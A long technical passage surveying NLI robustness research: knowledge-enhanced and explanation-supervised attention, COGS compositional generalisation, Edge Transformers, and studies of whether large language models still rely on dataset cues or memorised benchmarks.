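To pass the one-word test by Glockner and colleagues, a model needs information about how two words relate. Li and Sethy (2019), in *Knowledge Enhanced Attention for Robust Natural Language Inference*, put that information directly into the attention scores. They gave each of five WordNet relations its own attention head: synonym, antonym, more general term, more specific term, and co-hyponym (two words that share a more general term, such as "saxophone" and "guitar").

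In that head, a pair of words that has the relation gets a bonus b on top of its ordinary score:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + bB) V

B is a grid with a 1 for every related pair and a 0 elsewhere. With b = 10, the value Li and Sethy used for their two smaller models, the bonus overrides nearly everything else. Among ten tokens with otherwise equal scores, it raises the weight of a single related word from 0.1 to more than 0.999. The bonus adds no parameters, but the later layers still have to learn what it means when, for example, the antonym head puts nearly all its weight on one word.

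The decomposable model in the table processes each sentence separately and then applies attention between them, which is where the bonus goes. In the plain Transformer and BERT, the bonus applies only to pairs of words from different sentences. All the models trained on SNLI (accuracy in percent):

| Model | SNLI: plain | SNLI: with WordNet | One-word changes: plain | One-word changes: with WordNet |
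|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable, one layer between sentences | 86.0 | 86.3 | 50.3 | 71.1 |
| Decomposable, two layers between sentences | 87.2 | 88.5 | 54.1 | 79.4 |
| Transformer, three layers | 81.5 | 82.4 | 40.9 | 57.6 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 90.1 | 91.1 | 94.1 |

Despite their gains, the smaller models beat neither the simple WordNet lookup (85.8%) nor always answering "contradiction" (87.4%). BERT beats both, even without the bonus. Pre-training on ordinary text therefore improved accuracy on this test far more than WordNet did, although BERT is also about ten times the size of the other models.

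With the WordNet bonus, BERT matches the 94.1% that Glockner and colleagues estimated for people. But the test has only 47 neutral pairs, and BERT recognised 23% of them, up from 11% without the bonus. More training data also reduces the need for WordNet. When Li and Sethy trained BERT on SNLI and MNLI together, it scored 93.2% without the bonus and 93.9% with it.

A decomposable model trained with WordNet's relations still needed them at test time. Removing them lowered its accuracy from 81.3% to 57.2% on the one-word changes and from 88.5% to 79.6% on SNLI. The model had learned to use the relations WordNet supplied, so it would have little basis for judging words missing from WordNet.

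### Words that people marked as decisive

Human explanations can identify whatever determines a sentence pair's label, not only relations that a dictionary lists. For the e-SNLI dataset, crowd workers explained each SNLI pair's label and highlighted the important words. For the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" and the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed", the explanation is "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims".

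In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021) turned these explanations into attention targets. Apart from common words like "a", this explanation includes "dog" and "swims" from the premise and "dog" and "sleeping" from the hypothesis. Each of these four tokens gets a target weight of 1/4, and every other token gets zero. In the final version, they averaged the targets from the written explanations with those from the highlighted words.

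The guidance enters through the loss, so the attention formula stays the same. BERT predicts the label from the vector of a special token at the start of the input. Stacey and colleagues compare that token's attention weights in the last layer with the targets:

total loss = NLI loss + (λ / H) Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − dᵢ)²

Here aₕᵢ is the weight on token i in head h, dᵢ is its target, H is the number of supervised heads and λ sets the strength of the guidance (1 for BERT). If a head gave half its weight to a full stop and an eighth to each of the four important words, its penalty would be 0.5² + 4 × 0.125², or about 0.31. At test time, the model sees only the premise and hypothesis.

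BERT's last layer has 12 heads. The researchers supervised each one alone, ranked them by the resulting accuracy, and then supervised the top 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12. Supervising the top three worked best. The researchers think the heads have different functions, so training all of them towards the same target can do harm.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over 25 training runs on SNLI. SNLI-hard contains the test pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong.

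| Model | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI matched | HANS | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 89.77 | 79.36 | 72.28 | 56.83 | 31.81 |
| BERT, three supervised heads | 90.17 | 80.15 | 73.19 | 58.42 | 31.41 |
| BERT, extra supervised attention layer | 90.09 | 79.96 | 73.10 | 57.85 | 31.47 |

The gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI are small but very unlikely to be due to chance. The gain on HANS is less certain, because it is no longer significant after correcting for testing seven datasets. On MNLI, the gain from explanations was roughly a tenth of the 8.5 points that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's BERT lost when trained on SNLI instead of MNLI.

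Two controls suggest that the content of the explanations mattered. Adding the extra attention layer without supervising it didn't improve on plain BERT, so the added capacity doesn't explain the gain. Shuffling the targets within each sentence lowered accuracy to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard, both below plain BERT, so constraining attention arbitrarily is worse than not constraining it.

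Remedies rarely improve accuracy on both the original test and other data. In the same study, LIREx, a pipeline of four models that generates explanations and then uses them to predict the label, raised SNLI accuracy by 1.02 points but lowered MNLI accuracy by 0.85. Stronger models may benefit less from supervised attention, though, since it raised the SNLI accuracy of DeBERTa, a later encoder, only from 92.59% to 92.69%.

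### Do attention weights show what a model relies on?

Researchers often display attention weights to explain a prediction, but they disagree about whether this is justified. Some defend it because the weights are the proportions in which a head mixes its inputs, so a token with zero weight contributes nothing through that head in that layer.

A token's contribution to the output depends on both its attention weight and the value that the weight multiplies. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes 0.5, which is more than the 0.09 from a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1. Two tokens with the same value could swap weights without changing the output. In later layers, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens, so a large weight on a full stop may bring in information about the whole sentence.

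Attention weights can be misleading about which words a model uses. Stacey and colleagues used attention weights in the last layer to predict which words people had highlighted, and scored the predictions with F1 out of 100. Plain BERT scored 0.03 in the premise and 49.8 in the hypothesis. It must still have used the premise, because it got 90% of SNLI right, about 20 points more than classifiers that see only the hypothesis. Most likely, earlier layers had already combined the two sentences.

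After supervision, F1 rose to 56.9 in the premise and 69.1 in the hypothesis. Stacey and colleagues call the resulting model more interpretable. Its attention weights do look more sensible, but the model was trained to produce such weights and could still base its answer on something else. Nouns' share of the attention rose from 28% to 44%, while SNLI accuracy rose by less than half a point, so changing where a model attends evidently needn't change its answers much.

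Another experiment by Li and Sethy supports the same conclusion. They added the bonus only at test time to a decomposable model trained without WordNet, which forced some of its heads towards the related words. Its accuracy on the one-word changes rose only from 48.2% to 51.0%, because the rest of the network hadn't learned to use those words.

Attention still matters, since shuffled targets made BERT worse. But interventions, such as Bhaskar and colleagues' removal of attention heads, are better evidence of what a model relies on.

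### COGS

Some researchers have changed attention to help models combine familiar parts in new ways. Their usual test is COGS, a semantic parsing dataset from Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*. Semantic parsing means translating a sentence into a logical form. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", it is roughly

cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. The agent does the eating and the theme is what gets eaten. In the training data, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, but in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog", it is the object. The model must write like.theme(x₂, x₄), where x₄ is the hedgehog, and the answer counts as correct only if every symbol is right.

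The COGS training data deliberately leaves out all the combinations that the generalisation set covers, whereas MNLI has a few exceptions to the overlap heuristic. A program generated all the COGS sentences from a grammar. The training set has 24,155 examples and the generalisation set has 21,000, spread over 21 types of new combination.

Kim and Linzen trained a small Transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch. All three scored between 96% and 99% on ordinary test sentences, but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations. The Transformer did best, at 35%, and making it five times larger didn't help.

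Eighteen of the 21 types are lexical, meaning they pair a known word with a known structure it hasn't appeared in before. The models did much worse on the three structural types, scoring at or near zero. One puts a phrase such as "on the table" after the subject ("The cake on the table burned"), although such phrases came only after objects in training. The other two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training. In 90% of the errors on deeper nesting, the model ended its answer too early.

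### Relative positions and longer training

A Transformer needs information about word order, and the original design adds a vector for each position to the token's own vector. Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019), in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, set out how this affects the attention score between tokens t and s. In slightly simplified form:

absolute positions: (qₜ + pₜ) · (kₛ + pₛ) / √d

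relative positions: (qₜ + c) · (kₛ + pₛ₋ₜ) / √d

Here q and k are the query and key, p is a position vector, and c is a learned vector. If no training sequence has a 30th token, the model has never used p₃₀. With relative positions, the score depends on the distance between tokens, and distances of one or two occur in every sequence.

Encoding the relative positions of tokens, meaning how far apart they are, greatly improves accuracy in some tests. SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a model translates into a series of actions. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trained models on SCAN outputs of up to 26 tokens and tested them on longer ones. Relative positions raised a standard Transformer's accuracy from 30% to 72%, and that of a version that reuses its parameters in every layer from 21% to 100%.

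On COGS, relative positions raised accuracy from 80% to 81%. Almost all the improvement over Kim and Linzen's 35% came from ordinary training choices. They had used early stopping, which ends training once performance on held-out data from the training distribution stops improving. Turning this off in their code raised accuracy on the new combinations to 65%. Rescaling the word and position vectors, along with a few other changes to training, raised it to 80%.

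Csordás and colleagues' models scored 100% on the held-out data whether they got 62% or 80% of the new combinations right, so this score did not reveal the difference. MNLI accuracy was just as uninformative about BERT's progress on HANS. Csordás and colleagues had to study the generalisation set itself to find the better settings, because COGS has no separate validation set for new combinations.

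### Attention over pairs of tokens

*Systematic Generalization with Edge Transformers* (Bergen, O'Donnell and Bahdanau, 2021) describes a model that keeps a vector for every pair of tokens, instead of one per token as in ordinary attention. This gives the model a separate place to store how two words relate.

Suppose a text states that Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Cleo's mother. To work out how Ann relates to Cleo, a reader goes through Beth. The Edge Transformer updates the pair (i, j) in the same way, by going through every possible third token l:

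weight of l = softmax over l of (qᵢₗ · kₗⱼ / √d)

value for l = (V₁xᵢₗ) ⊙ (V₂xₗⱼ)

The query comes from the pair (i, l) and the key from the pair (l, j). V₁ and V₂ are learned matrices, x is a pair's current vector and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The new vector for (i, j) depends on the weighted sum of these values. With 100 tokens, a layer has to process a million triples, compared with 10,000 pairs in ordinary attention. Bergen and colleagues could train the model on inputs of up to about a hundred tokens.

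On COGS, the Edge Transformer scored 87.4%, while a comparable Transformer that also predicted the logical form as a graph scored 78.4%. It's less clear that the triangles caused the improvement, because the model still scored 87.8% when the researchers computed the values from only one of the two pairs. On a test of family relationships, the same change lowered accuracy. Models trained on problems with two or three steps got 58.1% of ten-step problems right with the full design and 30.7% with the change.

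The Edge Transformer's advantage also depends heavily on the form of the output. Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) is a set of generated questions, mostly about films, with new combinations in the test data. On average, the Edge Transformer found the full grammatical structure of 92% of the questions, compared with 69% for a Transformer that also shares parameters between layers. When the models had to translate the questions into database queries, the scores were 24.7% and 21.3%. Grammatical structure consists of links between pairs of words, and the Edge Transformer represents such links directly.

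*Towards Principled Graph Transformers* (2024) later gave a theoretical account of what this kind of attention can express, but the account doesn't cover what the network will learn from a given dataset.

### COGS and its successors up to 2026

*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (2022) found that BART and T5, two text generators, struggled with the structural cases despite their pre-training, while parsers that build a tree and combine meanings along it learned them fairly easily. In one of these parsers, the AM-Parser, a neural network chooses a type for each word and hand-written rules combine the types.

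SLOG, a 2023 successor to COGS, has a much harder structural part. According to *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026), it has 17 structural categories, including deeper nesting, phrases in new positions and questions with words like "what". Built-in rules like the AM-Parser's help only with the structures they suit. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026) gives the parser's average score as 70.8%, but its results vary widely between categories. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024), it was nearly perfect on deeper nesting, scored 20.7% on its weakest group of categories, and did worse than general text generators on most of them.

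Changing the training data can have a larger effect than any of the changes to attention. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) made the training sentences more varied in their abstract syntax. On the one COGS case that the paper classifies as properly structural, a Transformer's accuracy rose from about 2% to over 90%.

Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, examined how far the COGS training data supports the right answers. Without training a model, they counted a test sentence as covered if its pattern of grammatical positions occurs in the training data and each of its words occurs there in the same position. Only 26% of the test sentences qualify. Coverage rises to 69% if agents, themes and recipients count as the same kind of position, so that a noun seen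 in one may appear in another. Treating words of the same broad class as interchangeable raises it to 96%.

Generalizing correctly on COGS therefore requires assumptions that its training data don't establish. Interpreting "The baby liked the hedgehog", for example, requires the assumption that anything that can be an agent can also be a theme. An architecture or a more varied training set can encourage that assumption, but the original data are also consistent with a language in which hedgehogs are never objects.

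### Do gains on artificial sentences carry over to natural text?

The error reductions in this section differ about tenfold. Using WordNet removed a third of BERT's errors on the one-word changes, and the Edge Transformer made about 40% fewer errors on COGS than the comparable Transformer. Supervised attention removed only about 3% of BERT's errors on MNLI, but this is the only one of the three results that comes from naturally varied text in a dataset the model hadn't trained on.

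Results on COGS may matter elsewhere, because the sentence types it covers account for 70% to 80% of sentences in five collections of English, according to an analysis that Kim and Linzen cite. But COGS includes only cases in which the generalisation holds. For example, English speakers say "Emma donated the book to the museum" but not "Emma donated the museum the book", although "give" allows both. A model that recombined words too freely could get full marks on COGS and still accept the second sentence.

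Improvements don't always carry over from one artificial test to another. The settings that raised Csordás and colleagues' models from 35% to 81% on COGS left them at about 20% on new combinations in CFQ, roughly the same as earlier Transformers. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of COGS's logical forms affect scores so much that they undermine it as a test of meaning. Results can also differ when the task is translation. On one type of relative clause, a Transformer scored 4.7% in SLOG but 43.2% in *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024), possibly because the pieces of the correct translation all occur in the training data.

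To test the Edge Transformer on NLI, someone would have to pre-train it on ordinary text, which is difficult because it needs so much computation. Bergen and colleagues suggest a hybrid that stores pairs only for the most important words, such as the main nouns. If someone fine-tuned such a model on MNLI, HANS would be an obvious test. But BERT learned to handle HANS's subject–object swaps from a few hundred extra examples, with no change to its attention mechanism, so its failures there may not come from an inability to represent structure.

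## Do large language models still fail in this way?

Large language models (LLMs) still use cues when a dataset contains them, but they can also do well without them. In a November 2026 study, eight LLMs correctly labelled 93% to 98% of new NLI pairs whose writers had avoided the best-known cues. But the same models, like fine-tuned encoders, kept a good part of their accuracy on MNLI after the researchers deleted every noun, so some of their MNLI score probably comes from cues too.

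### What pre-training changed for encoders

Pre-training had already made models much less sensitive to a change of topic or style. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared pre-trained encoders with older networks on several tasks. In the table, the score before each arrow comes from a model trained on the same kind of text as the test, and the score after it from a model trained on another kind. The LSTM is a recurrent network with fixed word vectors. The first two rows give the correlation, multiplied by 100, between model and human judgements of how similar two sentences are. The other two rows give accuracy on film reviews.

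| Test text | Other training text | LSTM | BERT | Larger BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video captions | Photo captions | 85.9 → 38.3 | 92.4 → 89.5 | 93.9 → 90.5 | 94.9 → 94.3 |
| News sentences | Headlines | 46.7 → −1.9 | 78.8 → 69.9 | 81.6 → 63.6 | 86.8 → 75.5 |
| Short expert reviews (SST-2) | Long amateur reviews (IMDb) | 87.5 → 63.7 | 91.9 → 87.6 | 93.6 → 88.6 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Long amateur reviews (IMDb) | Short expert reviews (SST-2) | 89.9 → 78.0 | 91.8 → 87.5 | 92.9 → 88.3 | 94.3 → 92.8 |

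The larger BERT lost at least as much as the smaller one in every row, so size alone didn't help here, although it did on HANS. RoBERTa usually lost less than either, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this is because its pre-training data was larger and more varied. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because some of the older networks used word vectors computed from about 840 billion tokens, whereas BERT learned from about 3 billion.

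Pre-trained models were also better at detecting unfamiliar input. The researchers gave film-review classifiers text that wasn't a review, such as newsgroup posts, and treated low confidence as a sign of unfamiliar input. When the confidence threshold was set to catch 95% of the non-reviews, the LSTM wrongly flagged 92% of genuine reviews on average, compared with 33% for BERT.

On MNLI, BERT trained only on telephone calls stayed within one point of its original accuracy on letters and face-to-face conversations. This is weak evidence about whether BERT relies on cues, because cues carry over from one MNLI genre to another. BERT could therefore handle a change of genre and still fail on HANS.

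### Fine-tuning against prompting

An LLM can do a task from a prompt, without fine-tuning on a dataset that might teach it cues. Earlier comparisons often favoured prompting, but many compared a very large prompted model with a much smaller fine-tuned one. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) tested both methods on the same models. They gave each of seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, 16 examples from MNLI or RTE, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They then tested each model on the lexical overlap items in HANS, and repeated this with ten sets of examples.

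The table shows how many points higher the fine-tuned models scored on HANS, on average, than prompted models of the same size.

| Parameters | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

At equal size, fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting, but both methods were unreliable. Of the models prompted with MNLI examples, only the largest did well on HANS, and only in four of its ten runs. Results on paraphrases were too poor to compare the two methods, since only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models beat the majority baseline on QQP itself.

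Mosbach and colleagues also raised the number of fine-tuning examples to as many as 128. The smallest models improved on the original task but not on HANS, and the larger ones improved on both. In 2021, Utama and colleagues had found that more fine-tuning data made RoBERTa rely more on heuristics. Mosbach and colleagues attribute that result to RoBERTa's smaller size (350 million parameters). Awadalla and colleagues had found that larger fine-tuned models were hardly more robust in question answering, but they tested no model above 1.5 billion parameters.

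A fine-tuned model's HANS score could swing widely during training, so the final score depended on which saved version the researchers kept. Fifty random HANS items were enough to tell the good versions from the bad ones, but this check works only if researchers already know which weakness to test for.

#### Ten thousand examples instead of 128

A few dozen examples may be too few to teach a large model a dataset's habits. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, fine-tuned two commercial models on 10,000 SNLI pairs and tested them on 11 other NLI test sets. For comparison, they fine-tuned DeBERTa-large, an encoder, on all of SNLI (accuracy in percent):

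| Model | SNLI | Six harder test sets | Five easier test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 64.8 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 76.9 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |

Fine-tuning raised both models' SNLI scores by 7 to 10 points but lowered their scores on the harder sets by 5 and 11 points. Both still scored more than 10 points higher than DeBERTa-large on those sets, after fine-tuning on less than 2% as many examples.

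Part of the drop on the harder sets may come from how the researchers chose them. They classed a set as hard if fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, which favours sets where fine-tuning had lowered accuracy. This can't easily explain Gemini's larger drop, because Gemini's scores weren't used to sort the sets. Some of the lost accuracy may also reflect SNLI's labelling conventions, which the other datasets may not share, so the drop doesn't measure reliance on cues alone.

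Customers who fine-tune these commercial models can't change the loss function, which rules out most of the debiasing methods covered earlier. They can still choose the data. Stacey and colleagues replaced up to 1,500 of the 10,000 pairs and got these results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Replacement pairs | Six harder test sets | Five easier test sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| SNLI pairs the fine-tuned model got wrong | 59.4 | 78.6 |
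| SNLI pairs it was least certain about | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| SNLI pairs with three hypotheses joined into one | 60.8 | 78.9 |
| Short, simple pairs written by the LLM | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| Long, complex pairs written by the LLM | 60.9 | 82.2 |

Choosing misclassified pairs probably failed because so many had bad labels. One of the researchers disagreed with the labels on 54% of them, compared with 24% of the uncertain pairs and 4% of ordinary SNLI pairs. The long generated pairs were the best all-round choice, raising Gemini's score on the harder sets from 65.9% to 68.7%. But no replacement brought either model back to its prompt-only score on those sets.

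The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Mosbach and colleagues tested one heuristic instead of a range of datasets, and they used at most 128 examples, so their models had little chance to learn how MNLI's workers wrote. Stacey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lampinen and colleagues, which found fine-tuning less robust than prompting when a model had to reverse a stated relation or apply similar rules.

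### Judging a hypothesis by whether it is true

Prompting avoids fine-tuning a model on a dataset's cues, but the model can still acquire biases from pre-training. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B for what they call attestation bias, a tendency to answer "entailment" because the hypothesis matches something in the training text, regardless of the premise.

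The researchers first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, without showing it a premise. Then they swapped the relation in the premise for a random one. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They checked by hand and found that about 10% of the new premises happened to entail the hypothesis, so "entailment" is nearly always the wrong answer after the swap.

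When the three models had recognised a hypothesis as attested, they were 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as likely to wrongly answer "entailment" as when they had not.

A second habit is to rely on how common words are. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", but the second doesn't entail the first. Specific expressions tend to be rarer than general ones, so a model can often guess the direction of an entailment by checking whether the premise uses the rarer expression. Like lexical overlap, this cue is unreliable, and the models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to give a false "entailment" when the premise used the rarer expression.

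LLaMA and PaLM had only been pre-trained, so instruction-tuning can't have caused either habit in them. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that attestation bias looks like the hypothesis-only effect in encoders but comes from pre-training rather than the labelled dataset. A cleaner NLI dataset would therefore not remove it. The paper's remedy is to have the model write alternative versions of the question that are factually true, answer each one, and use those answers as further evidence. Like the test-time averaging described earlier, this changes the input and leaves the model unchanged.

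### Deleting the nouns again, in 2026

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated the word-deletion experiments on eight LLMs, using prompts for all of them. Four have public weights: Qwen3.8-27B, Muse Glimmer 30B, and two sizes of OLMo 3. The researchers used a hosting service to access the other four: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7.

A rerun of the encoder experiments gave nearly the same MNLI scores as before. On RTE, however, the published score of 47.3% after training without nouns seems to have come from a model that gave every pair the same answer. Three new runs averaged 62.9%.

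Because the systems start from different accuracies, the researchers measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each one retains:

retained share = (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%. Fine-tuned RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI and 72.8% without nouns, so it retained

(72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3) = 39.5 / 54.5 ≈ 72%

A share of 100% means no loss, and 0% means a drop to guessing.

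Deleting nouns also pushed many LLMs towards a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave its most frequent answer to 52% of ordinary MNLI pairs and 87% of those without nouns. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted each answer's average score across all items before picking the highest-scoring answer. If a deletion raises the score for "neutral" equally on every item, the subtraction cancels the increase. DeepSeek's retained share was 22% without the correction and 49% with it. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 returned no answer scores, so their figures are uncorrected and may be too low.

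| System | MNLI accuracy | MNLI retained without nouns | ANLI accuracy | ANLI retained without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 72 | 56.1 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 70 | 61.6 | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 68 | 51.4 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 63 | 75.2 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 56 | 71.4 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 49 | 57.7 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 47 | 55.6 | 25 |
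| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 36 | 63.6 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 43 | 77.9 | 38 |

The ANLI columns average its three rounds, and the RoBERTa tested there is a larger model that had trained on ANLI as well.

On noun-free inputs, the systems that answer directly all kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, where workers wrote the hypotheses to fool a model. Model size made little difference to the share kept on MNLI, which was almost the same for the larger and smaller OLMo, even though the larger one scored 10 points higher on ordinary ANLI. Putting noun-free examples in the prompt didn't help OLMo more than ordinary examples did, whereas training an encoder on noun-free data recovers much of the loss.

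Only Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, retained about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). Every other model retained at least one and a half times as much on MNLI. But Grok was tested on only 400 items per task, so chance alone could move its MNLI figure by about 10 points, and results from one model aren't enough to tell whether reasoning explains its smaller gap.

### Have the models memorised the benchmark?

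An LLM might recognise a damaged MNLI pair because the original was in its pre-training data. Researchers call this contamination. It would produce a high retained share without any cue, and MNLI has been on the web since 2017. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for signs of it in three ways:

- They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. It succeeded 43% to 70% of the time on tasks with sentence pairs, mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, success fell to between 23% and 35%, and ANLI's words were about as easy to restore as MNLI's.
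- They checked how improbable OLMo and Qwen found the least likely tokens in each item, since a model should find familiar text less surprising. For OLMo, the first two rounds of ANLI looked the most familiar, not MNLI.
- They searched for 13-word sequences in the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the OLMo models they tested. They found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round, which come from Wikipedia, but only 21% of MNLI's. Long hypotheses from either dataset almost never turned up.

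The models had therefore seen more of the source text for ANLI, where they retained less accuracy. The researchers also compared items whose premise was in the training data with items whose premise wasn't. In 73 of 80 comparisons, they found no reliable difference in how much the deletions reduced accuracy, and the differences in the other seven went in both directions. About four of the 80 would look reliable by chance alone.

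The search would miss a paraphrased copy of MNLI, and nobody outside the companies can search the hosted models' training data. These checks are therefore evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but they don't rule it out.

To test for cues, the researchers used a hypothesis-only classifier to split MNLI into easy and hard pairs, as Gururangan and colleagues had done. If a model relies on cues in the hypothesis, any change that leaves those cues in place should lower its score less on the easy pairs. OLMo 3 32B's score fell 7.5 points less on the easy pairs than on the hard ones when the nouns were removed, 10.2 points less when the words were shuffled, and 18.1 points less when the premise was removed. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern.

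Keeping only nouns and verbs reversed the advantage. With function words removed, including "not", "no" and "never", the easy pairs lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more than the hard ones. Memorising sentences wouldn't explain why the advantage disappears when those particular words are removed.

The four hosted models didn't show this pattern on MNLI. GPT-4o lost more accuracy on the classifier's easy pairs when the nouns were missing. The researchers don't establish why, but suggest that these models may use cues that a simple word-based classifier can't detect, such as word overlap.

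### New pairs that no model had seen

The strongest evidence comes from 368 new pairs whose premises are sentences from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026. Two other LLMs, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5, wrote the hypotheses in two styles. For the first, they followed MNLI's instructions and saw MNLI examples. For the second, they were told to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs whose labels all matched the intended one. That left 168 pairs in MNLI's style, 148 "cue-free" pairs, and 52 made from earlier and later versions of Wikipedia sentences.

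In the table, each cell gives the figure for MNLI-style pairs first and cue-free pairs second, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy | Retained without nouns | Retained with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100.0 / 97.3 | 72 / 47 | 49 / 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 99.4 / 98.0 | 75 / 57 | 50 / 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 98.2 / 94.6 | 73 / 54 | 59 / 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.8 / 98.0 | 54 / 45 | 50 / 68 |
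| GPT-4o | 98.2 / 94.6 | 60 / 51 | 56 / 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.4 / 96.6 | 53 / 49 | 46 / 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.2 / 93.2 | 52 / 37 | 42 / 68 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 98.2 / 93.9 | 50 / 42 | – |

When the nouns were removed, all eight models retained more on the MNLI-style pairs. When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained more on the cue-free pairs. None of the models can have memorised these pairs, so their use of cues explains the results better than memorisation does. Grok, which reasons before answering, fits the pattern here, so such reasoning doesn't stop a model from using cues.

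The accuracy column shows that the models get at least 93% of the cue-free pairs right when the sentences are intact, so they evidently don't need the well-known cues to draw these inferences. BERT, by contrast, got most HANS pairs wrong when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. But the cue-free pairs are an easier test than HANS, because their writers left cues out and didn't add misleading ones.

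Several features of the new pairs make the 93% to 98% estimate too favorable. Keeping only pairs with agreed labels removes the ambiguous ones, which may also be why the same models score much lower on MNLI itself. Most pairs had a single human label, and none of the volunteers was a native English speaker. LLMs wrote the hypotheses, which may make them easy for other LLMs. The cue-free pairs also still contain some cues, since the hypothesis-only classifier got 41.9% of them right, compared with 65.5% of the MNLI-style pairs.

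The comparison between the two styles has weaknesses too. Cue-free hypotheses are longer, and the difference is small for some models (53% against 49% for DeepSeek without nouns). All eight models were given the same pairs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eight separate experiments would be. The reversal is harder to attribute to chance because it is large for every model tested.

A model can also do well on damaged input because it learned the answer in training. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, five LLMs retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on yes/no questions when given no passage. A classifier given only the questions did no better than the majority baseline on recent ones, so the wording of those questions revealed little about the answers. The LLMs were probably using medical knowledge from training. That knowledge helps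 someone who wants a correct answer, but not someone who wants to know what a particular passage supports. Attestation bias also does harm in the second case.

### Citing the failures of outdated models

Most of the failures in the earlier sections belong to models that nobody would now choose for these tasks. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against presenting such results as facts about current systems. His main example is Jia and Liang's test with distracting sentences, which later papers often cited without mentioning which models had failed. These are F1 scores for the best model in that study and two later ones:

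| Model | Year | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet ensemble | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Between 2017 and 2019, the error on both distracting tests roughly halved, though both models still scored below people.

Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers from 2021 that analysed pre-trained models. None of them covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT. He thinks this does real damage because people who see a system work well will stop listening to researchers who say it understands nothing, including when those researchers warn about its harms. He also expects society to prepare badly for models more capable than the literature implies. He asks anyone who reports a failure to state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether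 someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

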